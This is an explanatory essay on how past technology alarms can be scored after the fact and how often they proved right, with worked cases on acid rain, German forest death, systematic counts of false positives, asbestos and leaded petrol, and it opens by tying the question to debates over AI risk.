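# The track record of alarms about technology, and what it implies for AI risk

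## What an alarm claims and how it can be judged afterwards

Scientists, campaigners and journalists have warned of disaster from pesticides, leaded petrol, radiation, genetically modified crops, nuclear weapons and computers. Some of these warnings were right, some were wrong, and many were partly right. People discuss this record today largely because of artificial intelligence (AI). Those who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous cite the disasters that never arrived, while those who fear it cite the dangers that governments ignored for decades. Both arguments require judging, years later, whether a given warning was correct, which is harder than it sounds.

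A warning, or alarm, is a public claim that a technology is causing, or will cause, serious harm. Risk requires both a hazard, which is something able to cause harm, and exposure, which is how much of it reaches people or nature. Acid rain is a hazard, but its effect on a lake depends on the ground. The geochemist Kulp, in *Acid Rain* (1990), compared two neighbouring lakes in the Adirondack mountains of New York. The rain on both averaged pH 4.3 (7 is neutral, lower numbers mean more acid, and each whole step is a tenfold change). Yet the lakes were near opposite extremes of acidity, because water loses its acid when it seeps slowly through lime-rich soil but keeps it when it runs straight off granite.

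A full warning makes five claims: that the harm exists, how it comes about, how large it is, when it will come, and what people should do about it. Some of these can be right while others are wrong. Someone may be right that a chemical injures people but wrong about the mechanism, or right about both but wrong by a factor of a hundred about the number of victims. Measurement alone can't settle the last claim, because it is partly a judgement about costs and values.

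A true warning is one whose central claim of harm later evidence bore out. A false alarm is one whose central claim later evidence contradicted, whether or not anyone acted on it. A warning is partially vindicated if some of its claims proved right and others wrong. Two more terms describe how governments responded. A false negative is a real danger that somebody warned about but nobody acted on in time. A regulatory false positive is a government measure against a risk that later evidence showed, with high confidence, not to exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, gives this last definition and sets the minimum for "high confidence" at 67 percent. This test is hard to meet because showing that there is no harm is much harder than failing to find any. Hansen and Tickner point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one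 substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has proven the harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies it to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and the European Union's treaty makes it a basis of environmental policy. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, legal texts differ on how much evidence the principle requires and how strongly it binds public bodies, but timely action always requires weaker evidence than scientists need to establish a cause. This affects how an alarm should be scored, because a person who says "act now, in case" claims less than one who says "this will happen", and a measure may have been sensible given the evidence at the time even if the harm never appeared.

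A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one, and a base rate is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. Anyone who says that "most scares come to nothing" is asserting a base rate, usually without naming the reference class. The base rate also depends on a verdict about how each case turned out, and those verdicts leave more room for judgment than one might expect.

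### Acid rain: the forecasts

Acid rain is a good case for seeing how an alarm can be judged afterwards. Coal-burning power stations give off sulphur dioxide, and both vehicles and power stations give off nitrogen oxides. In air and clouds, these gases turn into sulphuric and nitric acid, which come down in rain, snow and fog. By the late 1970s, dead lakes in the Adirondacks had made acid rain famous in the United States.

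The claims about lakes were the boldest. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine sceptical of the alarm, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declared in 1980 that acid rain had made north-eastern lakes a hundred times more acidic since 1940, and the National Academy of Sciences predicted in 1981 that the number of lakes killed by acid would more than double by 1990. The International Atlantic Salmon Foundation, a campaign group, went further, saying in a letter that acid rain had doomed 48,000 North American lakes and was affecting thousands of people physically, "some fatally". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reproduced the letter in its 1981 review, *The Debate Over Acid Precipitation*, and found no research to support the claim of deaths.

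Most of the work on forests and crops had taken place in laboratories or under tightly controlled conditions, and GAO reported broad agreement that damage on land was far less documented than damage in water. The worry about health was that acid water might harm people indirectly, by carrying heavy metals into drinking water and into fish that people eat. Some field data pointed to contamination, but none firmly showed illness.

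### What the assessment programme found

Congress had already ordered a study by the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), which was created in 1980 and spent a decade and $537 million studying acid rain. Its final draft called acid rain a long-term problem that needed pollution controls. The Bangor Daily News article *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster* reported that both supporters and opponents of steep cuts in sulphur welcomed the draft. NAPAP's director, James Mahoney, rejected the "more extreme views" that acid rain was a flat-out crisis or no problem at all.

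The warning about lakes was right about the cause. Industrial pollution was responsible for most of the acidification in the East, contrary to what the fossil-fuel industry had argued, but Reason's *No Pap* (1990) stressed that only 4 percent of the sampled lakes were acidic. Baker, Herlihy, Kaufmann and colleagues (1991), in *Acidic Lakes and Streams in the United States*, used an EPA survey of the acid-sensitive parts of the country to estimate that there were 1,180 acidic lakes and 4,670 acidic streams. Acid from the atmosphere was the dominant source in 75 percent of those lakes and 47 percent of the streams. The estimate of 1,180 is far below the letter's 48,000 doomed lakes, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the letter also covered Canada and was about the future.

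Even the share of lakes counted as damaged depends on how damage is defined. According to Kulp's summary of the national survey, 2 percent of the lake area in the Adirondacks, the worst-hit region, had a pH below 5, and 10 percent had a pH below 6. Few fish species can sustain a population below 5, while most sport fish tolerate anything above 5.5, so someone judging the alarm could defend either threshold, and the choice changes the estimate of damage fivefold. Measuring lake area instead of counting lakes probably lowers the estimate too, since large lakes hardly acidify.

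NAPAP's assessments mostly did not support the alarm about forests. In 1990 it found "no evidence of widespread forest damage" (quoted in CityLab, 2013), although red spruce were dying. Its next assessment, NAPAP (1998), named red spruce at high elevations as the only significant forest damage in the country with strong evidence that acid deposition was a primary cause. Trees near mountaintops are exposed to cloud water, which has two to five times the concentrations of sulphur, nitrogen and acidity found in rain. The acid kills spruce indirectly, by lowering their tolerance of cold, so that they lose foliage to frost winter after winter and some eventually die. Elsewhere NAPAP saw no comparable damage, only a gradual loss of calcium and other nutrients from the soil, which it expected to weaken the nutrition of many forests over decades. The verdict also depends on when it is made, because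 the Hubbard Brook Research Foundation later drew on newer research to argue that acid deposition had stressed trees in parts of the Northeast, where NAPAP in 1990 had accepted only the case of the high-elevation spruce.

The salmon campaigners' health warning, "some fatally", may have been true for a reason they hadn't given. The 1998 assessment cites an EPA estimate that the sulphur controls Congress passed in 1990 would prevent between 400 and 5,700 premature deaths in 1997 alone. The estimate assumes that sulphates cause the harm that studies associate with them, and NAPAP acknowledged that other pollutants or some uncontrolled factor might explain part of it. If the estimate is even roughly right, the emissions that cause acid rain did kill people, but through fine sulphate particles in the air they breathed rather than metals in their drinking water. A strict scorer would give the warning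 no credit because it had the wrong cause of death, while a lenient one would give it some for identifying the right source of pollution.

### Forest death in Germany

The forest alarm was much more dramatic in West Germany, where it was called *Waldsterben*, or forest death. Kandler, in *The air pollution/forest decline connection*, describes forecasts that spruce and pine with symptoms would need felling within three years and that the spruce and fir of the Black Forest would die off within ten. In 1983 the German Board of Forest Economy expected an extra 10 million cubic metres of timber to be cut the following year, about a fifth of the normal annual harvest.

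The government began annual surveys on a grid of plots four kilometres apart, grading trees by how much foliage they had lost. Between 1984 and 1992, tree mortality did not rise and no substantial extra felling was necessary. Forest inventories in the southern states showed faster growth. Officials in Baden-Württemberg, which contains the Black Forest, reported that standing timber, annual growth and annual cut in public forests had all risen by almost 20 percent in 20 years. An analysis of 7,016 survey sites found that damage correlated with tree age, elevation and fast-draining soil, but not with air pollution.

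Kandler's wider conclusion that pollution played no significant part deserves some caution, because he was a party to the dispute (he declares the theory "refuted" in his subtitle) and foliage surveys are poor instruments for identifying causes. But the forecast of mass death did fail, and it doesn't seem to have failed because people acted on it, since sulphur dioxide in West Germany's industrial areas had already fallen drastically before the alarm began. Kandler does not deny that sulphur dioxide kills trees. It had destroyed conifers around the Ruhr at the turn of the century, and it was still killing them on the ridge of the Ore Mountains, on the border between eastern Germany and the Czech Republic. Newspapers and broadcasters often used photographs of that ridge to illustrate *Waldsterben*.

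### A scare or a real risk?

Bast and colleagues in 1994 and Wildavsky in 1995, all critics of environmental regulation, held that acid rain posed little or no threat to America's forests, crops, lakes or health. Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk. The two sides do not disagree much about the facts, since Hansen and Tickner accept NAPAP's statement that most forests were not known to be affected. But the critics were in effect judging by the size of the harm, while Hansen and Tickner count any hazard combined with exposure as a real risk, and include acid rain because acid deposition had harmed some highly sensitive forests.

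Each rule has some merit, but each ignores something important. Under Hansen and Tickner's rule, a forecast that the nation's forests would die gets the same score as a forecast that spruce would die on a few summits. Kulp put the high-elevation red spruce at less than 0.01 percent of the forested area east of the Mississippi. Under the critics' rule, a national average hides a real, local and possibly lasting loss. A scientist interviewed by the Bangor Daily News about frost damage in spruce seedlings said its importance "depends on your point of view," since it matters to people who love mountain forests but not to New England's timber production, which uses trees from lower down.

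Scoring the five claims one at a time avoids some of this.

| Claim | Acid rain, United States | Forest death, West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The harm exists | Right for lakes and high-elevation spruce; wrong for crops | Wrong as a general dying of forests; right for the Ore Mountains ridge |
| How it comes about | Right for most acidic lakes; wrong route for health | Poorly supported: damage did not follow pollution |
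| How large it is | Campaigners far too high | Far too high |
| When it comes | Probably too soon for lakes | Wrong: no mass death within ten years |
| What to do | Sulphur cuts helped, slowly | Sulphur cuts helped conifers near the Ruhr; liming did not help in one trial |

The American warning's score is least certain on timing. Kulp thought that many of the acidified lakes might have been near their present acidity by the 1930s, which would make a doubling in the 1980s unlikely, but he conceded that the timing was uncertain. The score for the remedy is firmer. After the controls of 1990, EPA monitoring found that in three regions a quarter to a third of the affected lakes and streams were no longer acidic, and NAPAP concluded that the benefits of the programme could far outweigh its costs. On this scoring, the American warning was partly vindicated, because it was right that there was harm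 and right about the main cause. The German warning was a false alarm in its central claim.

### Whose alarm, and whose reassurance

The American score also depends on whose claims are judged. According to GAO, most scientists in 1981 believed that acid rain was the primary cause of acidification in vulnerable lakes, that it had done some damage to aquatic life, and that its effects on land and health were poorly understood. Nearly all of that has held up. In a later review, GAO described the damage to water as well documented but geographically limited, and saw no present cause for concern about crops. A poor score for the salmon letter is not evidence that science failed, because the letter's claims were not those of most scientists.

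Experts do not always make sober forecasts. In Germany, the loudest predictions of forest death came from professors. According to Kandler, much of the scientific community accepted them, while many experienced forest scientists and foresters had doubts. *Waldsterben 1.0 in den 1980er Jahren*, a history by the campaign group BUND Naturschutz in Bayern, describes how the group's regional officer and the forest botanist Peter Schütt coined the word "Waldsterben" on a press trip in 1981. Headlines such as "The German Forest is on its Deathbed", collected in Bate's *Great forest rescue*, drew on academic sources. Scoring expert alarm separately therefore requires finding out what the range of specialists believed, including those whom reporters did not contact.

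Reassurances are predictions too. Kulp, a former research director of NAPAP, wrote in 1990 that at current levels of acid rain its measured effects would not increase significantly over the next half century, that red spruce was at most a possible exception to the good health of American forests, and that effects on human health were hypothetical. He was right about crops and, so far as NAPAP could tell in 1998, about most forests. But by then the most sensitive Adirondack lakes had kept losing their capacity to neutralise acid even though sulphur pollution had fallen, the evidence on spruce had become strong, and the health effects he had called hypothetical were estimated at up to 5,700 deaths a year. His reassurances were also only partly right, and less so than his confident tone suggested.

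Some reassurances did worse. According to the European Environment Agency, the makers of leaded petrol dominated research on it from 1925 until the 1970s and maintained that "normal" levels of lead in blood were natural and therefore safe. Lists of failed alarms, including the sources of the 88 alleged false positives that Hansen and Tickner examined, rarely come with a matching list of failed reassurances, so they cannot show whether alarms or reassurances have been wrong more often.

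## How often alarms proved right: the systematic counts

Measuring how often alarms come true requires a list of alarms chosen without regard to outcome and a consistent rule for judging each one. Of the two research projects that come closest to this, one found that 42 percent of alarms were false and the other found that under 5 percent were. Much of the gap comes from how each project selected its cases and defined a false alarm.

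### Thirty-one health warnings

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist and engineer Allan Mazur reassessed 31 health warnings that had become public controversies between 1948 and 1971, on subjects including water fluoridation, the insecticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and the birth control pill. He judged 18 warnings valid and 13 not, according to a review of the book in the magazine *Resources*. Mazur took the cases from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, and he wanted old ones because 30 to 50 years of later research had settled many of the disputes.

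Of the 31 warnings, 58 percent were true. If they were a random sample of warnings of this kind, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of underlying shares that fit the result reasonably well) would run from about 41 to 74 percent. The count is therefore compatible with most such warnings being false, or with nearly three quarters being true.

This sample's great merit is that Lawless drew it up while many of the verdicts were still open. But he collected controversies, so it leaves out warnings that nobody took up. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, over 40 case studies from 1947 to 1973 were available for re-judging. The final sample has 31, so some were dropped, perhaps because they had little to do with health. Mazur's publisher quotes a reviewer for the journal Choice, who remarked that nobody had made a comparable study of warnings that were ignored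 and later proved true. Adding the ignored warnings could raise the 58 percent if most were like the early warnings about asbestos or lead, or lower it if most came from cranks.

Mazur also classified every case as true or false. That split is useful for his main aim, finding early signs that distinguish true warnings from false ones, but it doesn't account for a warning that was right about one harm and wrong about another.

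### Eighty-eight alleged false positives

Critics of the precautionary principle argue that it leads governments to regulate many risks that are trivial or don't exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked the critics' examples. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. They agreed that four of the 88 were false positives. Hansen and Tickner described the study again in 2013 and published a verdict on every case.

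The researchers counted a case as a false positive only if a government had acted against the risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels counted as government action, but ordering more research or adding a substance to a list of chemicals of concern did not. For evidence, the researchers went first to international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then to national agencies and academies, and to journal articles only if neither had reviewed the question. If expert panels disagreed, the researchers did not call the case a false positive unless they could explain the disagreement in a way that most scientists in the field accepted.

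The 84 rejected cases went into five further categories. Adding up the verdicts on the individual cases gives these totals:

| Category | What puts a case there | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | There is both a hazard and exposure to it | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer; radon in houses |
| "The jury is still out" | Hazard or exposure is uncertain, or experts dispute the evidence | 32 | Breast implants; mobile phones |
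| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm and no government acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism; coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | The critics considered one danger and left out another | 7 | Nuclear power; hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Risk trade-off | Acting against one risk creates another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat; Alar, a chemical used on apples |
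| False positive | A government acted and the risk was not there | 4 | Saccharin; swine flu; food irradiation; southern corn leaf blight |

Only two of the six categories, real risk and false positive, indicate whether an alarm was right. The alarm about the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine was false by the definition used here, but it is not counted among the false positives because no health agency restricted the vaccine. In 1998 Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Large studies then found no association, and in 2004 ten of the authors withdrew their support for the findings. The alarm was harmful because it led fewer British parents to have their children vaccinated.

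A count can just as easily miss true warnings by classing them as trade-offs. Nitrites in cured meat stop the growth of the bacterium that causes botulism, but they also react in the body to form nitrosamines, which are known carcinogens. American regulators decided against a ban and in 1978 ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. The nitrite left in the meat eventually fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. The people who raised the alarm had identified a real hazard, and the remedy reduced it without bringing back botulism.

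"Too narrow a definition of risk" is the category most open to argument. Some critics hold that fear of accidents unjustly stopped the building of American nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Hansen and Tickner answer that severe accidents do happen, as at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that the critics leave out radioactive waste and cost. They also show that the industry was in trouble before the accident. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine. This is a good reply to the claim that alarm alone stopped construction, but a weaker defence of the alarm itself, because expensive electricity isn't the harm the protesters had warned about. Hansen and Tickner add in a footnote that the case could equally be classed as an unregulated alarm, because no government had formally imposed the halt.

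### The four that counted

Food irradiation kills insects and bacteria with gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams. American regulators approved it for canned bacon in 1963 and withdrew approval in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, among other effects. New approvals then stopped until the 1980s. In 1981 the WHO reviewed the research and concluded that food irradiated at doses below 10 kilograys was safe to eat, and later reviews by national and international committees agreed.

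Hansen and Tickner think the 1968 decision was reasonable on the evidence of the time. They limit their verdict to people who eat the food, because they did not find similar evidence of safety for the workers who irradiate it. This shows how hard it is to place an alarm in this category, even after decades of animal studies.

Southern corn leaf blight devastated American maize in 1970. The following year, the US Department of Agriculture had more maize planted because it expected the blight to return and destroy much of the harvest. The blight did return, but it did less damage, probably because the weather had changed. In 1976, officials began vaccinating the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The government also required a cancer warning for saccharin because the sweetener causes bladder tumours in rats.

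Only two of the four false positives, saccharin and irradiation, involve a technology or a manufactured product. The other two are a disease of maize and a strain of influenza. The rest of the 88 also include natural hazards, such as radon, a gas, and aflatoxins, which are poisons made by moulds. The figure of "four out of 88" is therefore only loosely a finding about technology.

### How the share moves

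Four false positives out of 88 cases is 5 percent, but the researchers reached no verdict about the alarm in dozens of those cases. Excluding them leaves 28 real risks and four false positives, so 12.5 percent of the alarms with a verdict were false.

Unregulated alarms raise the figure further. The MMR alarm and the 1981 claim that coffee caused half of all pancreatic cancers look safe to count as false. The economist Julian Simon, a scathing critic of environmental alarms, reports in *Bad Environmental and Resource Scares* that the researchers behind the coffee claim reversed their conclusion in 1986. The other nine unregulated alarms are less clear, because the category shows only that governments did nothing.

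| Cases counted | False | Total | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88 | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Real risks and false positives only | 4 | 32 | 12.5% |
| The same, plus MMR and coffee | 6 | 34 | 18% |
| The same, plus all 11 unregulated alarms, if every one was false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| The same, plus all 32 undecided cases, if every one was false | 47 | 75 | 63% |

The last row is an upper bound, not an estimate. Still, the share can range from 5 to 63 percent without changing any of the researchers' firm verdicts. For questions about regulation, 12.5 percent is a fair reading of the list. For alarms in general, whether or not a government acted, 18 to 35 percent seems more accurate, which is not so far from Mazur's 42 percent.

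The two projects also overlap, which allows a rough check on their verdicts. Seven of the 88 entries cite Mazur's book as a source for the claim that the alarm was false, but Hansen and Tickner accepted none of the seven as a false positive. They left the cranberry scare of 1959 (over a suspected carcinogen in a herbicide) undecided, although Resources describes that alarm as false. They classed two others, mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate (MSG), as real risks. If Mazur had scored both as false and was wrong, his total would rise from 18 to 20 true warnings out of 31, or 65 percent. That is well inside the interval, so a few wrong verdicts would not overturn his overall result.

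### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, praised the idea of the 88-case study but criticized its execution. He argued that Hansen and colleagues labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated actual or even potential harm. He complained that they treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper limits as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as established causes. He also objected that they counted a company's contamination of its own product as a reason to call a risk real, and took assumed exposure of children to contaminated soil as evidence that fears about dioxin were justified. Such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as "real", which would be another explanation for why the study found so few false positives.

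Several entries on the list support him, and MSG is probably the clearest. Singh's *Fact or Fiction?* (2005), a Harvard Law School student paper, describes how the popular press fed a stream of anecdotes about "Chinese Restaurant Syndrome" while scientific studies repeatedly indicated that MSG was safe at ordinary levels. A student's survey is weaker evidence than a WHO review, but Hansen and Tickner give no reason in their chapter for rating MSG a real risk. They may have done so because they count any hazard with exposure as a real risk, and almost anything is a hazard at some dose.

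Cox's self-contaminated product seems to be benzene in Perrier water, and his complaint about soil fits the entries for dioxin and for Times Beach, a Missouri town evacuated because of dioxin in its soil. Dropping these three cases and MSG from the count would leave four false positives among 28 settled cases, or 14 percent. Counting all four as false alarms would give eight among 32, or 25 percent. Cox's objection could therefore double the share of false alarms, but the critics' lists would still contain many genuine dangers, including second-hand smoke, radon and the destruction of the ozone layer, which don't depend on loose criteria to count as real.

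More fundamentally, as Cox's examples suggest, the two verdicts have different standards of proof. The researchers called an alarm false only if they had high confidence that there was no risk, and scientists and regulators generally accepted that conclusion. To call an alarm real, they required evidence of a hazard and of exposure, with no stated level of confidence. An alarm with patchy evidence can therefore count as real or stay undecided, but it can hardly ever count as false. These standards suit people who want to know whether a government has clearly wasted its effort, but they are a poor way to estimate how often alarms are wrong.

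In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner responded to the charge of subjectivity. They conceded that other researchers might sort the cases differently or define a false positive more broadly, for instance by including official statements that frighten people into needless action. But they said they had made their sorting as open as possible so that others could repeat it. With so many cases, they were also confident of their main result, that many of the alleged false positives weren't false positives and that the literature contained few genuine ones. This answers the worry that a few verdicts are wrong, but not the complaint about unequal standards, because errors in the same direction don't average out, even over 88 cases.

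### Who put the cases on the list

Even perfect verdicts on the 88 cases would not give a base rate for alarms. Hansen and colleagues looked only for alarms that somebody had denounced as false, so the 5 percent is the share of those accusations that passed a strict test. A warning that everyone accepts as true would rarely attract such an accusation, and a false alarm that people quickly forgot might never get into a book. In the printed list, Lieberman and Kwon's collection of "unfounded health scares" is a source for 28 entries and a 2001 work by Milloy for another 15, together nearly half the cases.

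Collections of ignored warnings have the opposite bias. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001, contained 14 case studies, all of them false negatives. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. The second volume, in 2013, added the chapter on false positives and nine more chapters on neglected health hazards, including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and vinyl chloride. The editorial team chose the topics with advisers. These cases show how long governments can ignore good evidence, but they can't show how often early warnings are right, because they exclude the warnings that proved wrong. The introduction also counts bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and the subject of one of the nine chapters, as a false negative, while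 Hansen and Tickner, in the same volume, cite it as a current dispute with significant uncertainties.

Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Their four false positives come from a search of accusations, while their false negatives come from a set of chosen case histories, so the two counts have no common denominator. They also conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution, but this doesn't easily follow from a low count. They themselves suggest that present procedures help minimise false positives, because rule-making is slow, industry can sue, and agencies have to weigh costs against benefits. If so, the alarms that lead to regulation are the better-supported ones. A government that acted sooner and on weaker evidence would presumably produce more false positives, though it would also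 catch more real dangers.

Wildavsky (1997) took a sceptical view in *But Is It True?*, which examined famous American alarms from the cranberry scare to global warming. According to a New York Times reviewer, he concluded that claims of imminent catastrophe, apart from ozone depletion, were "mostly false, unproven, or negligible." This verdict groups false claims with unproven ones, which may still turn out to be right, and with negligible harms, which are real but were exaggerated. It also counts unproven cases against the alarms, whereas Hansen and colleagues refused to call such cases false.

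Simon's chapter, written in the mid-1990s, shows how wrong a list can go when its compiler sets out to expose scares. At least ten of the alarms he lists as "definitely disproven threats" appear among Hansen and Tickner's real risks, including radon, aflatoxins, PCBs (industrial chemicals once common in electrical equipment) and asbestos in schools. Some of these are open to reasonable dispute, but the finding that lead lowers children's IQ is not, and Simon lists that as disproven too. He also complains that nobody had proposed bringing back leaded petrol.

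None of these collections is a count of predictions that civilisation would collapse. Mazur's cases are health warnings, and the 88 are mostly about food, drugs and pollution, with a few global threats such as ozone depletion and climate change. Each case counts once, whatever the size of the harm, so MSG weighs as much as global warming. The shares of 58 and 12.5 percent are therefore weak evidence of how often warnings of extreme and unprecedented harm prove right.

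Simon used his list of scares that he believed had come to nothing to judge a new and much larger alarm, global warming. He reasoned from "the history of such environmental scares" that it would probably be one more passing concern, barely worth considering ten years later. This was a base-rate argument whose reference class consisted of alarms he had already judged false.

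## Chemical pollutants: warnings from injured workers, wildlife and laboratory animals

Simon's list of disproven threats included lead, asbestos and coffee, although the warnings about them rested on very different evidence. People have usually learned that a chemical is dangerous because workers who handled it fell ill, wild animals died or stopped breeding, or laboratory animals developed tumours. Some of the best-founded warnings came from illness among workers, yet governments took decades to act on two of the clearest.

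### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and manufacturers used it in insulation, textiles and brake linings. Commercial mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect factories for the British government, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. The government's medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that nobody refuted her report or followed it up.

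A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in the carding room when he started. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that the disease was now less likely because factories took more trouble over dust. The inquiry did not check the man's story or examine the remaining workers, and did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. In the same year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers.

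Bartrip, in *Too little too late*, argues that only hindsight makes it seem that the British government knew of the danger and did nothing. Before the late 1920s, he says, there were only isolated references to the danger, no compelling medical evidence and no sustained call for regulation. He has a point, since a government survey of the industry in 1910 and 1911 had found no serious hazard, and experiments on animals had produced only mild scarring of the lungs. But Gee and Greenberg complain mainly that nobody investigated the danger properly. Deane herself had said that reliable comparisons of death rates were missing.

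A thorough investigation followed in 1928 and 1929, after doctors had described a case in which they could rule out other causes. The Factory Department's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* recorded asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of the 363 workers studied. Nobody with less than four years' service had it, while 66 percent of those with 20 years or more did. Such a steep increase with years of work is hard to explain by anything but the dust. The figures were probably too low, because the study left out people who had already quit through illness.

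Dust rules followed in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process. They did not cover people such as insulation workers, who used asbestos and breathed more of the dust. Inspectors brought two prosecutions under the rules in the next 37 years.

Doctors reported lung cancers in asbestos workers during the 1930s, and in 1953 the manufacturer Turner Brothers asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to study deaths at its Rochdale factory. Doll found that men with 20 or more years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company's directors tried to suppress the result, but he published it in 1955. Doctors in South Africa then traced 47 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane around the lungs or abdominal organs that hardly ever occurs without asbestos. All but two of the patients had earlier contact with the mineral. Some had never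 worked with it but had played on waste dumps as children, and a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

Most experts accepted this link by 1964. Yet Britain's new dust limit of 1969 did not account for cancer, and the epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that one worker in ten would get asbestosis even at the permitted level. According to The Independent, the limit was based on a single company study, and one of the men who did the study later admitted that it was "not adequate for the purpose". Britain banned all asbestos in 1999.

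Counted from Deane's report, the delay was 101 years. If Bartrip's view of the early evidence is right, the count should start in about 1928, and the government responded to asbestosis within three years, though weakly. Either way, the ban took another 35 years after the danger of cancer was no longer in serious dispute. Dutch figures give some idea of the harm such a delay can do. A study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. Greenpeace, an environmental campaign group, paid for that estimate, but most of the reduction follows from the decades that pass between exposure and disease.

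Peto estimated in 1999 that about 250,000 people in the European Union would develop mesothelioma over the following 35 years. Gee and Greenberg put the likely total, including lung cancer and asbestosis, at up to 400,000 deaths. The World Health Organization now attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos at work.

### Why factories make a danger easier to see

Workers are usually exposed to a chemical at far higher doses than the public, and an employer's records can show who was exposed and for how long. Suppose a study follows a group in which two people would ordinarily die of lung cancer. If the chemical multiplies the risk by ten, about 20 will die, and the excess will be obvious without statistical analysis. If it raises the risk by a tenth, the expected number goes from 2 to 2.2, which a study of that size cannot detect. But if a whole country were exposed, the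 smaller increase could kill far more people than the larger one did in the factory.

A rare disease helps for the same reason. Mesothelioma has so few other causes that a cluster of cases points almost directly to asbestos. Lung cancer was harder to trace to asbestos once smoking became common. In later studies, asbestos alone raised the risk about fivefold, smoking alone about tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold. Many victims had therefore been exposed to both, and each industry could blame the other.

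None of this tells anyone what happens at low doses, and that was the question in the dispute over leaded petrol.

### Lead in petrol: the men who went mad

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid additive that keeps petrol from igniting too early in the engine, a fault known as knocking. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who discovered this use, later invented CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The lead additive was hard to sell because doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets. When the service asked the industry about this, Midgley replied that the company had given the matter serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", but was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

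In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee describe how five men at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died within days in October 1924, after hallucinations and violent paranoia. Another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more workers had died at DuPont and General Motors plants. DuPont workers called their plant "the house of butterflies" because they kept hallucinating insects.

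The day after the fifth death in New Jersey, the government's Bureau of Mines published animal tests that found no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the tests, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, had the right to criticise and approve the drafts. Critics, including the editor of a leading journal of industrial medicine and the dean of Harvard Medical School, called the work inadequate because it used too few animals for too short a time.

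In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington, which lasted less than seven hours. Industry representatives argued that the dead workers had been careless and that motorists would be exposed to lead in a quite different form and dose. The second argument was reasonable up to a point, because the effects on a man who handles concentrated tetraethyl lead in a factory are a poor guide to the effects on a child beside a road. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, agreed that street poisoning would look different but thought this made it more dangerous. He predicted that it would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed.

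The Surgeon General appointed a committee of scientists, who had seven months to study 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, as long as regulations controlled how the fuel was distributed and used. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and said that research must continue. But the Public Health Service never carried out the long-term studies, and for the next 40 years the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive.

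### A control group full of lead

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who directed a laboratory founded with lead industry money, made the main scientific case that tetraethyl lead was safe. He compared men who handled it with other men in the same plant, whom he treated as unexposed. Both groups had lead in their bodies, and Kehoe concluded that some lead must be natural and therefore harmless at ordinary levels. When critics objected that everyone in the plant breathed the fumes, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too, in the food, the utensils and the villagers' excreta.

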